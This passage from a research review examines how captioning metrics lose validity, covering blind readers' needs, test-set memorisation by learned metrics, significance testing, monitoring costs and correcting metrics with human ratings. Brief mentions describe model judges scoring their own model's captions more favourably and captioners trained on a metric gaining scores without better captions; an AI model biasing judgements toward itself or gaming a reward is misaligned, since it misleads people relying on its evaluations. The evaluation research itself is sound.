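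Ordinary CLIPScore can't reflect this change because it doesn't use the article. A version that uses the article lowered its score for only 44 per cent of the descriptions in a small test set, and for 49 per cent after further training. A metric can therefore correlate with human ratings without measuring something that strongly affects how useful a description is to blind readers.

Some qualities are hard for sighted people to judge. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2025), six blind and low-vision people rated descriptions meant to help them walk through streets, including how afraid the descriptions made them feel. They wanted a short overview followed by details, with directions and distances in metres or steps rather than general warnings about cars. When the team moved to 25 sighted annotators, it replaced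 the question about fear with things the annotators could check against the image, such as hazards and invented content.

Blind readers can't check a caption against the image. *CANVAS* (2026) cites research showing that blind users trust confidently worded captions too much. A standard based only on their preferences could therefore reward confident mistakes. It also needs sighted people to check accuracy, while blind people judge usefulness.

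### Audio description

Audio description is narration that tells blind viewers what is happening in a video. In a pilot study for *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues, 2026), blind and low-vision people said the worst problems were narration over speech, long unexplained silences and descriptions out of step with the action. A metric that compares only the words of a description with a reference can't detect any of these problems.

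*Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (Do, Barajas and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely people's and models' ratings of audio descriptions match those of experts. Three accessibility experts rated 30 descriptions of ten videos on six qualities, including accuracy, choice of what to describe, and timing. Another 25 people and 19 vision-language models then rated the same descriptions. A rater earned two points for matching the experts' score exactly, one for a score one step away, and none otherwise.

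People did slightly better than models on most qualities, but the two groups overlapped substantially. The models' reasons were much weaker. One reason in Gemini 1.5 Pro's output, for example, was that some narration could fit into pauses in the dialogue, but there were no pauses. Human raters more often pointed to a particular moment and explained what was wrong.

Similar scores therefore don't show that people and models judged the same things. Do and colleagues note that a rater can also come close to the experts' scores by staying near the middle of the scale. Those scores were a compromise, since the team used the median when all three experts disagreed. Ratings varied most on "equal", which covers whether a description preserves the programme's meaning without distortion or bias.

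Blind professionals helped design this study, but no blind or low-vision viewers took part in the main ratings. Venugopalan and colleagues did ask such viewers to compare human and machine descriptions. In 28 comparisons, seven participants preferred the human description 15 times and the machine description 13 times. The difference is far too small to show which was better overall. Preferences also varied by person and type of video, which suggests that there may be no single answer.

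### Captions for training other models

Developers use some captions, which no human reads, to train models that answer questions about images and models that generate images from text. In *CAPEval*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested whether the same captions work best for both kinds of model.

They broke long human descriptions of 300 images into lists of facts. A language model then judged whether a caption stated each fact correctly, got it wrong or didn't mention it. Coverage is the share of facts the caption mentions, rightly or wrongly, and precision is the share of those mentions that are correct. They also used captions from ten models to train two image-understanding systems and two image generators, changing only the captions. The table gives average test scores for five of the ten models.

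| Captioning model | Coverage | Precision | Understanding | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.5 | 86.1 | 60.2 | 73.5 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 62.0 | 85.4 | 61.0 | 72.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.5 | 72.6 | 57.3 | 71.0 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 48.3 | 65.2 | 58.5 | 70.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 41.2 | 50.4 | 59.2 | 65.6 |

Which captioning model is better depends on what its captions are used for. Captions from LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B produced better understanding systems than those from InternVL3.5-8B, but much worse image generators. A metric that ranked the two models correctly for one purpose would therefore rank them wrongly for the other.

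Liu and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effects of coverage and precision:

test score = β₀ + β₁ × coverage + β₂ × precision

For understanding, only coverage was a significant predictor. A ten-point increase in coverage was associated with a gain of 1.2 points in one system and 2.2 in the other. For generation, only precision was significant, and a ten-point increase was associated with gains of 1.9 and 2.4 points.

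This explanation is less certain than the change in order. Across the ten captioning models, coverage and precision correlate at 0.81, so their effects are hard to separate. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B also did better than InternVL3.5-8B on understanding despite its lower coverage. Precision counts only mistakes about listed facts, so an invented object that contradicts none of them does not lower the score.

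### When raters disagree

An average rating can hide disagreement among raters. Suppose ten people rate two captions from 1 to 5. All ten give the first a 3, while five give the second a 1 and five give it a 5. Both average 3, but half the raters find the second caption excellent and the other half find it useless. A metric that correctly predicted both averages would give the two captions the same score.

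Reporting the spread of ratings separately for each group of readers would preserve information about disagreement. This matters most when the disagreement reflects real differences in need. Kim and colleagues found that blind and low-vision participants had mixed preferences between detailed and concise descriptions, so a single score for length or detail would be wrong for some of them.

Another option, which Clark and colleagues also recommend, is to test whether a caption helps someone do something. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People Visual Questions* (2025) used questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about images. The model described each image without seeing the question, and researchers checked whether the description answered it. They still had to use their own judgement when neither of the descriptions being compared did, but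 the question gave them a much clearer standard than overall quality.

Giving blind readers a task can also get around their inability to check a caption's accuracy. They could answer questions about an image using only its caption, and a sighted person could check their answers against the image. A fluent caption that confidently states an error would fail this test even if the reader liked it.

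The result would still apply only to that kind of task. In Dessì and colleagues' test, people used a caption to pick out one of ten similar video frames, which favours captions with small distinguishing details. Someone who wants a quick impression of a family photograph may not need those details.

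## How can evaluators detect that a metric has lost validity?

To find out whether a metric still works, evaluators need to collect new human judgements of captions from current systems and check where the metric's scores differ from those judgements. A correlation with human judgements from the paper that introduced the metric can't replace this test, because it applies to the captions in that paper's test sets and can be high for reasons unrelated to how well the metric ranks good captions.

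### Why published correlations can hide a problem

Metric papers usually report one correlation per dataset. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026), for example, puts the highest figure for each dataset in bold but gives no margins of error. On Flickr8k-Expert, the reference-free version of Rigel has a tau of 59.9, compared with 59.7 for its closest competitor, G-VEval. When Zhang and colleagues compared metrics on that dataset, the differences had margins of error of about 0.6 points, so a lead of 0.2 could easily be chance.

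A single figure can also hide how badly a metric ranks the better captions, because most of tau comes from detecting the worst ones.

Most of the rated captions are short, too. Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026), in *BEiTScore*, trained a metric in two stages. The first used many long captions and taught the metric to tell true captions from ones altered to give wrong counts, positions or actions. The second trained it on human ratings. Skipping the first stage lowered the smaller version's tau only from 61.5 to 60.9 on Polaris and from 55.3 to 54.6 on Nebula. They conclude that such rating sets aren't enough to assess a metric, because the ratings mostly reflect whether a short caption matches the image overall.

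### Test captions in the training data

A learned metric can also score well because its training data included the test captions. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by matching images on their pixels and captions on their exact text, since file names differ between datasets. The table shows how much of each test set also appears in each training set.

| Training set | Metrics trained on it | Polaris test | Nebula test | Spica test |
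|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | Polos | 0 | 24.4% | 43.3% |
| Nebula | DENEB | 50.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Spica | Pearl, Rigel | 68.4% | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The Spica training set shares captions with the Polaris test set, and for 96.7 per cent of these the average human rating is also identical. Training a metric on Spica therefore gives it the human ratings for about two-thirds of the Polaris test set.

Retraining without the duplicates lowered Pearl's tau on Polaris from 61.32 to 57.61, but lowered DENEB's by only 0.55. Both results are averages over three training runs.

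Removing training data can weaken a metric even if it hasn't memorised anything, so the team also looked at where Pearl got worse. When they removed the duplicates, its tau fell by 6.4 points on the duplicated captions but by only 1.2 on images that were never in its training data. When they removed the same amount of similar data but kept the duplicates, Pearl kept its full advantage on the duplicated captions. That advantage also grew with training, from 2.5 points after one pass through the data to 10.4 after five. Together, these results are strong evidence of memorisation.

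DENEB gained much less from its duplicates than Pearl did, partly because Nebula stores each caption once, with its average rating. Spica stores every rating separately, so Pearl trained on each duplicated caption about six times per pass. The two metrics also differ in how readily they memorise. The amount of overlap therefore doesn't show how much a score is inflated.

The papers that introduced Polos, DENEB, Pearl and Rigel tested their own metrics on sets that had almost no overlap with the training data, so those results remain valid. The overlap is a problem for comparisons between metrics. Three of the papers compare against Polos on Nebula, although Polos's training data contain a quarter of that test set. These duplicates raise the Nebula score of a metric with Polos's design by about 1.7 points.

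Gomes and colleagues trained BEiTScore on both the Polaris and Nebula training sets and reported results on both test sets. Nobody has retrained it without the duplicates, so the size of any inflation in these results is unknown. The duplicates can't have inflated its tau of 60.2 on Flickr8k-Expert, because that dataset shares nothing with either training set.

### How small a difference can the test sets detect?

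Zhang and colleagues also tested which differences between metrics are larger than chance would explain. They repeatedly drew random samples of images from each test set, recalculated the difference between two metrics each time, and corrected for the number of comparisons. The eight best metrics on each test set form 28 pairs, and the last column shows how many of those pairs differed significantly in overall tau.

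| Test set | Entries | Pairs of captions for the same image with different ratings | Pairs of top metrics separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 26,122 | 539 | 12 of 28 |
| Spica | 15,238 | 308 | 10 of 28 |
| Nebula | 3,298 | – | 1 of 28 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 16,992 | 14,605 | 15 of 28 |
| Composite | 11,982 | – | 20 of 28 |

Polaris has the most entries of the five, but many are obvious mismatches or repeated ratings of the same caption. It is especially weak on the most practical question, which is whether a metric ranks two captions for an image in the same order as people do. With 539 such caption pairs, an agreement rate of 72 per cent has a margin of error of about 4 points. On this measure, neither Polaris nor Spica could distinguish between the two metrics in any of the 28 possible pairings.

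Polos, DENEB and Pearl don't rank in a consistent order on the three newer sets either, and only one of the nine differences between them was significant. On Flickr8k-Expert, Composite and a related Flickr8k set, eight of nine differences were significant, and Pearl always came first and Polos last. But those sets have the oldest captions, so the order may not hold for current captions.

Zhang and colleagues propose five rules for comparing learned metrics:

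1. Rank a metric on a test set only if its training data contain none of that set. If necessary, retrain it without the duplicates.
2. Report tau for all captions and for those above the lowest score. Where the ratings allow it, also report how often the metric picks the better of two captions for the same image.
3. Test differences between metrics on the same samples of images, correct for the number of comparisons, and state which metrics are tied with the leader.
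4. Train each metric at least three times, and explain how the final version was chosen from each run.
5. Show how well one person's rating does on the same captions, as a guide and not as an upper limit.

The fourth rule matters because results can vary widely within one training run. On Flickr8k-Expert, versions of Pearl saved after different passes through the data differed by up to 5 points.

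These rules would make published comparisons much more reliable, but they can't show whether a metric works on captions unlike those in the test sets. Testing that requires new captions and new judgements. Evaluators can use one set of judgements for several checks. The set should cover human captions, captions from the systems being compared, and captions from at least one clearly weaker system. Judges shouldn't know who or what wrote each caption.

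### Score human captions as an extra system

To check whether a metric favours machine captions, evaluators score held-out human captions against the same references as the machine captions. The coefficient that Kasai and colleagues estimated then shows how strong this bias is.

Evaluators need human ratings for this check, since a higher metric score for the machine captions doesn't by itself show bias. They also need carefully written human captions. If the human captions are careless, the machine captions may get both higher ratings and higher metric scores, and the result won't show how the metric scores good human writing.

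In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for a metric that covers captions from different sources. It must not favour any source. It must also distinguish good captions from bad ones within each source, which a metric that is fair on average may be unable to do.

The researchers studied live television captions, which transcribe speech instead of describing images. They surveyed 216 caption users, most of them deaf or hard of hearing, who rated clips with the original broadcast captions and with captions from speech recognition. People probably produced most of the broadcast captions, though the researchers couldn't confirm this. The table covers captions synchronised with the sound. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

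| | Broadcast captions | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers' quality rating, 1 to 7 | 5.09 | 5.20 |
| Word error rate | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| Correlation between error rate and rating | −0.69 | −0.39 |

Word error rate clearly fails the first condition. Speech recognition had half the error rate of the broadcast captions, but viewers rated the two almost equally.

The evidence on the second condition is weaker. Error rates varied less among the speech recognition captions. By the range restriction formula, this alone would weaken the correlation from −0.69 to about −0.56. With only 70 clips, the rest of the weakening could be due to chance.

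### Separate close pairs from distant ones

A metric's overall agreement with people depends on how many of the caption pairs are close in quality. In CapArena, the GPT-4o judge without reference captions agreed with people on 74 per cent of the easiest pairs and 56 per cent of the closest. The same judge would agree with people on 65 per cent of pairs in a test with equal numbers of each, but on just under 60 per cent if four-fifths of the pairs were close.

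Evaluators should report the metric's agreement with people separately for caption pairs that are close in quality and pairs that are far apart, and have a second person judge some pairs of each kind. If the metric's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other both fall, the pairs have probably become harder. If only the metric's agreement falls, the metric is the more likely cause. Agreement well below chance on pairs that are far apart, where people rarely disagree, is strong evidence that the metric has lost validity.

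Evaluators must use human judgements to decide which pairs are close, as CapArena did. If they used the metric's own scores, they would miss close pairs that the metric wrongly scores as far apart.

### Compare win rates for each system

Evaluators can see which systems benefit from a metric's mistakes by comparing each system's win rate under the metric with its win rate under human judgment, as Cheng and colleagues did for METEOR and the GPT-4o judge.

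Random errors, as well as favouritism, can make a system's win rate under the metric differ from its human win rate. Suppose a metric picks the wrong caption in 20 per cent of pairs, whoever wrote the captions. A system that people prefer in 80 per cent of its comparisons would win 68 per cent under the metric, and one that people prefer in 20 per cent would win 32 per cent. Such errors pull all win rates towards 50 per cent but don't change the systems' order. A clearer sign of bias is two systems with similar human win rates but very different win rates under the metric.

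The check needs many comparisons for each system. If the human and metric verdicts differ on 35 per cent of a system's 200 comparisons, the gap between its human and metric win rates has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With 800 comparisons, the margin is about 4 points.

### Check whether the metric finds flawed captions

Evaluators can also ask people to accept or reject each caption, then calculate the metric's AUC for predicting those decisions, as Khedia and colleagues did in CaptionBench. The AUC shows whether the metric can detect errors that people consider serious enough to correct, but not whether it can rank two acceptable captions.

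Accepted and rejected captions must be scored against the same references. The team first used only corrected captions as references. For a clip with three corrections, an accepted caption was scored against all three, but a rejected caption was scored against only two, because comparing it with its own correction would be unfair. Having fewer references can lower a caption's score regardless of its quality, so the team repeated the test with identical references for both groups. The AUCs for BLEU-4 and the CIDEr-style score were then between 0.500 and 0.526, still close to chance.

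Evaluators should also decide in advance how large a correction must be to count as a rejection. Annotators corrected 47.4 per cent of Qwen3.8-27B's overviews and 41.5 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Counting only corrections of at least 16 words reverses the order, with 12.0 per cent for Qwen and 16.0 per cent for Gemini. A metric that ranks Gemini higher would therefore agree with the annotators if every correction counts, but not if only these larger ones do.

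Looking only at rejected captions can produce false patterns. Among the rejected parts of CaptionBench's timelines, factual errors and omissions were correlated at −0.52, which could suggest that models invented less when they left out more. Across all the parts, the correlation was −0.01. The false pattern arises because annotators reject a part only if it contains an error, so a rejected part with no factual error must contain some other kind, such as an omission.

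Another version of this check uses deliberate errors and needs no human ratings. Gomes and colleagues asked GPT-4o to alter accurate descriptions, for example by swapping who does what or changing a number, and tested whether metrics scored the originals higher. A different model had written the altered captions used to train BEiTScore, so BEiTScore couldn't pass just by detecting patterns specific to one model's writing. Failing this check shows a definite weakness, but a metric that passes may still miss the mistakes captioning models actually make.

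### Compare the metric with trivial baselines

Evaluators learn little from a metric's agreement rate unless they know how well a trivial rule would do. Every test should include caption length as a baseline, because it is easy to calculate and slightly outperformed METEOR in CapArena.

Evaluators can check whether a metric merely measures length by repeating the test on pairs of captions of nearly equal length. If the metric then agrees with human judgments only at chance level, but people still agree with each other, length probably explains most of its earlier success.

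Other baselines show whether a metric benefits from using the image or from a complex design. Zhang and colleagues included a text-only baseline that compares the meaning of the candidate and reference captions. Its tau on Composite was 55.1, almost the same as the 55.4 of RefCLIPScore, which also uses the image. They also fitted a simple weighted sum to the CLIP features that Polos uses. Its results were statistically tied with those of Polos on the three newer test sets, so there is no sign that Polos's neural network helps on those captions.

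### How many judgements does monitoring take?

A team that relies on a metric can repeat these checks regularly. Suppose the metric used to match people's choices on 75 per cent of pairs, and the team wants to know if this falls to 65 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of judgements needed in each period is

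n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new agreement rates. The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates, as (1.96 + 0.84)². Here n is 7.85 × (0.1875 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.01, or about 325. In CapArena, each judgement took an average of 142 seconds, so 325 would take about 13 hours.

| Agreement falls from 75% to | Judgements per period | Hours per period |
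|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 6 |
| 65% | 325 | 13 |
| 70% | 1,250 | 49 |
| 73% | 7,550 | 298 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many judgements. To detect a fall of two points, evaluators would need more judgements in each period than the 6,522 in all of CapArena. Regular monitoring is therefore practical only for detecting large falls.

If the team knows the old rate precisely from a large earlier test, it needs only about 155 new judgements to detect a fall to 65 per cent.

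The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, but several judgements about one image usually aren't. The number needed is then multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgements per image and ρ is the correlation between them. In CaptionBench, the correlation between different models' failures on the same clip was 0.055. If a metric's mistakes had the same correlation, six judgements per image would raise the number needed from 325 to about 415.

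Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A team that runs 12 independent tests at the 5 per cent level has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so it should confirm any apparent fall in validity with a new sample before abandoning the metric.

The mix of close and distant pairs must also stay the same from one period to the next.

### When to test again

Some changes call for a new test before the next scheduled one. The table lists proposed triggers and shows which have direct evidence and which rest on judgement.

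| Trigger | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Captions come from a new model family, especially the judge's own | Evidence | Judges tend to rate their own model's captions too favourably |
| Captions become much longer or shorter | Evidence | CLIPScore and CIDEr lost their agreement with people on CapArena's long captions |
| Developers train a captioner on the metric | Evidence | Huang and colleagues raised ROUGE-L without reliably improving captions |
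| The type of image or purpose of the captions changes | Evidence | METEOR did much better on CapArena than on descriptions of art |
| The judge model, its prompt or its settings change | Evidence | Zhang and colleagues changed one judge's tau by up to 3 points through how they read its score |
| The leading systems' scores become very close | Judgement | A small bias is then enough to reverse their order |
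| A year passes without a test | Judgement | Several small changes may have accumulated |

CaptionBench illustrates why a new model family matters. Khedia and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to list the errors in captions from five models. It found an average of 1.19 errors per caption in its own captions and between 1.64 and 2.48 in those of the other four models. Yet human annotators corrected Gemini's overviews more often than those of the other four. Gemini's captions were the shortest, which may explain some of the low count. Kimi K3 showed the same tendency as a judge, finding 0.48 errors per caption in its own captions and 0.74 in the others.

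The evidence shows that these changes can matter, but not how large they must be before a new test is worthwhile. A cautious rule is to test the metric again whenever typical caption lengths fall outside the range covered by the last test. Once a metric becomes the training reward, it is safest to stop using it as the only evidence of progress. The same applies when the metric is used to choose the best of several captions, since this also favours captions that it overrates.

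A team that uses a commercial model as a judge may not know when the model has changed. To check, the team can score the same few hundred captions every month, which requires no new human judgements. If the scores shift, the model has changed and needs to be tested again. If they stay the same, the model is probably unchanged, but it may still be wrong about captions from newer systems.

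## What should evaluators do about a metric that no longer works?

Evaluators who replace a metric that has lost validity can't compare the new scores with years of published results from the old metric. They can sometimes keep it instead, by correcting its scores with a few human judgements or by using it only where it still works.

### For and against fixed metrics

Chen and colleagues built the COCO evaluation server to give researchers a fixed set of metrics, because they had been using many different ones, and two programs for the same metric often worked differently. If one server runs the same version of each metric on the same test images, a score from 2015 can be compared with a score from 2020. N-gram metrics also cost almost nothing to run, and anyone with the captions and references can reproduce a score exactly. A commercial model judge is harder to reproduce, since its owner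 may change or withdraw it. Fixed metrics also make it harder for developers to pick whichever metric favours their system.

In the THumB paper, Kasai and colleagues argued instead that researchers should update metrics regularly as captioning systems improve, because the ratings that justified the older metrics mostly covered old systems, such as the 2015 COCO entries. Their follow-up added that a metric that underrates human-like text discourages researchers from building systems that produce it. For example, a team might abandon a change that makes its captioner mention the rainbow over the fire hydrant if the change lowers the CIDEr score.

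Comparability is a weaker reason to keep a metric fixed than it seems, because captions with equal scores may still differ in quality. In THumB, human captions and Up-Down's much worse ones received almost equal CIDEr scores. Cost and reproducibility are stronger reasons, but they don't require an old metric, since any open metric with a recorded version can be cheap and repeatable.

### What researchers use

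Most captioning researchers have kept the old metrics. Berger and colleagues found that papers since 2019 have reported four to five metrics on average. When the team grouped 20 metrics by how closely their scores correlate, the five most common, from BLEU to SPICE, all fell into the same group, so reporting all five adds little to reporting one. A weighted sum of the five, fitted to human ratings, had a correlation of 0.231 with THumB's ratings, compared with 0.224 for CIDEr alone.

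Two little-known metrics did much better. BLIP2Score, which compares the caption with the image using the BLIP-2 model, reached 0.449. MPNetScore, which compares the meanings of the candidate and reference sentences, reached 0.404. Earlier comparisons had missed both because the metrics first appeared in the experiments of papers on other subjects.

Researchers also collect less of the evidence needed to check their metrics. Every captioning paper in the survey from 2010 to 2014 included human evaluation, but the share has generally fallen since 2015. Of the 94 papers with human evaluation, only 19 reported whether their results were statistically significant and six reported how well annotators agreed. The use of newer metrics has grown in recent years, though, so reliance on older ones may be weakening.

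Machine translation researchers had the same problem, even though they tested new metrics every year. Kasai and colleagues found that 68 per cent of translation papers from two 2021 conferences used only BLEU to evaluate systems, while 5 per cent used newer metrics such as COMET. They suggest that system developers value consistent, easily available metrics, and that few want to install and run each new one.

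### Leaderboards that rank metrics too

The bidimensional leaderboard was designed to remove that work. A system developer uploads captions, translations or summaries, and a metric developer uploads a program that scores them. The leaderboard then works as follows:

1. It runs every metric on every system's text.
2. It ranks the metrics by their Pearson correlation with expert ratings of individual texts.
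3. It ranks the systems by the metric with the highest correlation.

The leaderboard also builds an ensemble, which predicts the human rating from a weighted sum of metric scores. It chooses the weights w to minimise

Σ (human rating − predicted rating)² + λ Σ |w|

The first part is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty on the weights. Raising λ pushes more weights to exactly zero. The team chose a λ that left three metrics, so other researchers need to run only three programs to calculate the ensemble's score.

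The team tested the ensemble by fitting its weights on the ratings of all systems but one, then using those weights to score the remaining system. Repeating this for every system shows how well the ensemble would score a new, unrated system.

| Task | Best single metric | Its correlation | Ensemble's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-to-English translation | COMET | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| English-to-German translation | COMET | 0.49 | 0.51 |
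| News summaries | COMET | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| COCO captions | RefCLIPScore | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The ensemble failed on summaries because the ratings of one outlier, a version of GPT-2 that had not been trained on the standard summarisation data, had a disproportionate effect on the weights. Without that system, the ensemble beat COMET. This is a serious weakness in a tool meant for new systems, since a new kind of system may well be an outlier too.

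Despite the tie on COCO captions, the ensemble was more biased towards machine captions than RefCLIPScore alone, by 0.24 standard deviations compared with 0.09. It combined RefCLIPScore with its text-only version and CIDEr, which both favour machine captions more strongly than RefCLIPScore does. The four systems on the COCO leaderboard were all machines, so fitting the weights to their ratings did not penalise this bias.

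Berger and colleagues' ensemble, EnsembEval, is a weighted sum of nine metrics, with the weights fitted to Polaris. It had the highest correlation on all five rating sets they tested, including 0.466 on THumB. It helps most when metrics disagree about a detail. In one example, a caption mentioned a blanket that no reference did, so Polos scored it low and BLIP2Score scored it high. The ensemble's score fell between those two and was closest to the human rating.

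EnsembEval, an ensemble of captioning metrics, gives CIDEr and RefCLIPScore negative weights, probably to offset their overlap with other metrics. Those weights depend on how the metrics' scores are related on the machine captions in Polaris. If that relationship changes for newer captions, the weights may be wrong, so an ensemble needs the same regular testing as a single metric.

The bidimensional leaderboards give each version of the ensemble a signature that records its weights, its λ and the metrics it uses. Researchers can cite the signature so that others can reproduce the score even after the ensemble changes. The leaderboards also save every system's text, so newer metrics can score older systems.

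The leaderboards lack a supply of new human ratings. Their metric rankings are based on ratings of the systems available when the leaderboards began, and Kasai and colleagues left regular updates to future work. Adding a much stronger captioner would produce new scores but no evidence that those scores are right. The published results are from January 2022, and it is unclear whether anyone still maintains the leaderboards.

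### WMT's yearly test

Machine translation does regularly get new human ratings from WMT (2026), which uses them both to rank systems and to test metrics.

The 2026 metrics task at WMT, the machine translation conference, requires metric developers to score new translations without seeing the human ratings. This prevents the kind of memorisation that Zhang and colleagues found in captioning metrics. WMT released the test set on 23 July and closed submissions on 2 August.

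*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* describes the 2025 round, which tested 48 metrics and model judges on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems each. The 48 included BLEU and other old metrics as baselines. On individual segments, three of the baselines, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, did better than trained metrics that had been strong in recent years. A developer who chose a metric from an earlier round and never rechecked it would have missed this change.

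Other research teams contribute challenge sets, which contain translations designed to expose particular weaknesses in metrics. In 2025, these sets showed that some metrics gave good scores to fluent text that had little to do with the original.

*In the Blind* (2026) counted 102,060 human annotation items in the 2026 release, with 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems. At one minute per item, that would take about 1,700 hours. A yearly test of English captions could be much smaller. CapArena needed about 257 hours of judging to show that CLIPScore had failed.

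Automatic tools can reduce the work a little. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), earlier research found that people who revise automatic error annotations instead of starting from scratch save up to 12 per cent of their time. This is risky when the ratings will be used to test metrics. If annotators overlook some of the tool's mistakes, the ratings will agree too well with that tool and similar metrics.

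WMT also changes how it measures agreement. In 2025, its main measure for individual segments was how often a metric ranked two translations of the same text the way people did, including ties. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that the 2026 measure was a correlation based on score differences between pairs. Results from the two years can't be compared directly, but WMT publishes its ratings and metric scores, so researchers can recalculate older results with the new measure.

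### Correcting a metric with a few human judgements

A metric can still save some human work even when its scores are biased. Suppose a team wants to know the average human rating of 10,000 captions from one system but can afford only 200 ratings. It draws 200 captions at random, has people rate them, and runs the metric on all 10,000. The estimate is

human mean on the sample + w × (metric mean on all captions − metric mean on the sample)

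For example, the 200 captions might have a mean human rating of 3.80 and a mean metric score of 0.70, while the mean metric score over all 10,000 is 0.72. The sample therefore seems slightly worse than the full set. If w is 2.5, the estimate is 3.80 + 2.5 × 0.02 = 3.85.

This correction is zero on average for any metric and any value of w, because a random sample's mean score matches the full set's mean on average. The estimate therefore stays unbiased. If the metric overrates every caption from this system by 0.10, both metric means rise by 0.10 and the correction doesn't change. CIDEr's bias towards machine captions would cancel in the same way if the team makes a separate estimate for each system.

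The metric's quality affects only the precision of the estimate. Let σₕ and σₘ be the standard deviations of the human ratings and metric scores, ρ the correlation between them, and n the number of rated captions. If the full set is very large,

variance = (σₕ² − 2wρσₕσₘ + w²σₘ²) ÷ n

This is smallest when w = ρσₕ ÷ σₘ, which gives

variance = (1 − ρ²) × σₕ² ÷ n

An estimate from human ratings alone has a variance of σₕ² ÷ n, so adding the metric multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². The number of ratings needed for a given precision falls by the same factor. In the example, if the standard deviation is 1.0 for the ratings and 0.2 for the metric scores, and ρ is 0.5, then the best w is 2.5. The standard error falls from 0.071 to 0.061, which would take about 267 ratings instead of 200 without the metric.

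The table applies the formula to Berger and colleagues' correlations with THumB's ratings. The last row is hypothetical.

| Metric | Correlation | Human judgements saved |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.10 | 1% |
| CIDEr | 0.22 | 5% |
| CLIPScore | 0.32 | 10% |
| MPNetScore | 0.40 | 16% |
| BLIP2Score | 0.45 | 20% |
| EnsembEval | 0.47 | 22% |
| A much better metric | 0.80 | 64% |

A weak metric therefore means the team has to pay for more ratings, but it doesn't make the result wrong. These savings are only a rough guide, because the correlations cover captions from several sources. The actual savings depend on the correlation within a single system's captions, which may be lower.

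Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied this method to language systems in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They proved that no other unbiased method could do better in general, given the same metric and ratings. But the method cut costs by only 7 to 13 per cent in their tests on summaries and answers to questions.

Disagreement among raters is part of the reason. If ratings of the same caption vary as much as the captions' true quality does, a metric that correlates at 0.8 with true quality correlates at only 0.57 with a single rating, and the saving falls from 64 to 32 per cent. Clearer instructions for raters can therefore save as much money as a better metric.

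Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends the idea to other statistics, such as medians and regression coefficients. Its basic version sets w to 1, which can increase the variance. If the metric is rescaled to have the same spread as the ratings, this weight multiplies the variance by 2 × (1 − ρ), so a metric with a correlation of 0.4 raises the variance by 20 per cent. A later version estimates the best weight from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) addresses how to compare metrics by the human work they save.

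These methods depend on several conditions:

- **The rated captions must be a random sample of the full set.** Ratings of last year's system can't correct the scores of this year's. WMT's 2025 evaluators rated only the half of the texts that systems had translated most differently, so the simple formula would not give a system's average quality on all the texts.
- **The metric must not have been trained on the sampled ratings.** Otherwise it will match them more closely than it matches the rest, and the correction will be biased.
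- **The sample must be large enough to estimate w.** Using the same ratings to choose w and calculate the mean creates a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. A team can avoid it by choosing w on one part of the sample and applying it to another.
- **The full set must be much larger than the sample.** If people rate a quarter of the captions, a metric with a correlation of 0.8 saves only 48 per cent when the team wants to know the system's quality on similar images in general.

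The human ratings remain the standard, so any bias that the raters share will stay in the estimate.

To compare two systems, the team can have people rate both systems' captions for the same images and use the difference between the two ratings in place of a single rating. The metric's score is then also a difference, and the more strongly the two differences correlate, the fewer human ratings the team needs. This correlation will probably be low when the systems are close in quality. The team would then see a wider margin of error, whereas uncorrected metric scores could rank the wrong system first without any warning.

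### Narrowing what a metric is used for

If evaluators can't afford regular human ratings, they can use the metric only for conclusions it still supports. The table lists some test results and the uses that would still be reasonable for each.

| Result of the test | Remaining use |
|---|---|
| Near chance on close pairs, but no sign of bias | Removing very bad captions, or comparing systems over many captions |
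| Overrates all machine captions by a similar amount | Comparing machines with each other |
| Overrates one model's captions | Comparisons that leave out that model |
| Scores rose in training but captions didn't improve | Comparing captioners that weren't trained on the metric |
| Ranks pairs wrongly even when they are far apart | None for this kind of caption |

Detecting very bad captions is the easiest use of these metrics to defend. Most of them already do it very well on the three newer rating sets. A metric with an AUC of about 0.97 might detect 85 per cent of the very bad captions while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest.

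When hopeless captions are rarer, a smaller share of the captions a metric flags are actually hopeless. Suppose a metric flags 85 per cent of hopeless captions and 5 per cent of acceptable ones. If 10 per cent of a set of 10,000 captions are hopeless, it flags 850 hopeless captions and 450 acceptable ones, so 65 per cent of the flags are right. If a better captioner produces only 1 per cent hopeless captions, the metric flags 85 hopeless captions and 495 acceptable ones, so only 15 per cent of the flags are right. A person should therefore check flagged captions before anyone deletes them, especially because a metric may also give low scores to good captions with unusual wording.

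A metric can also help check human ratings. If a metric agrees well with people on individual texts, Kasai and colleagues suggest using it to flag ratings that are probably wrong. A second person should then rate each flagged text without seeing the metric's score, since changing ratings to match the metric would make later tests of the metric meaningless.

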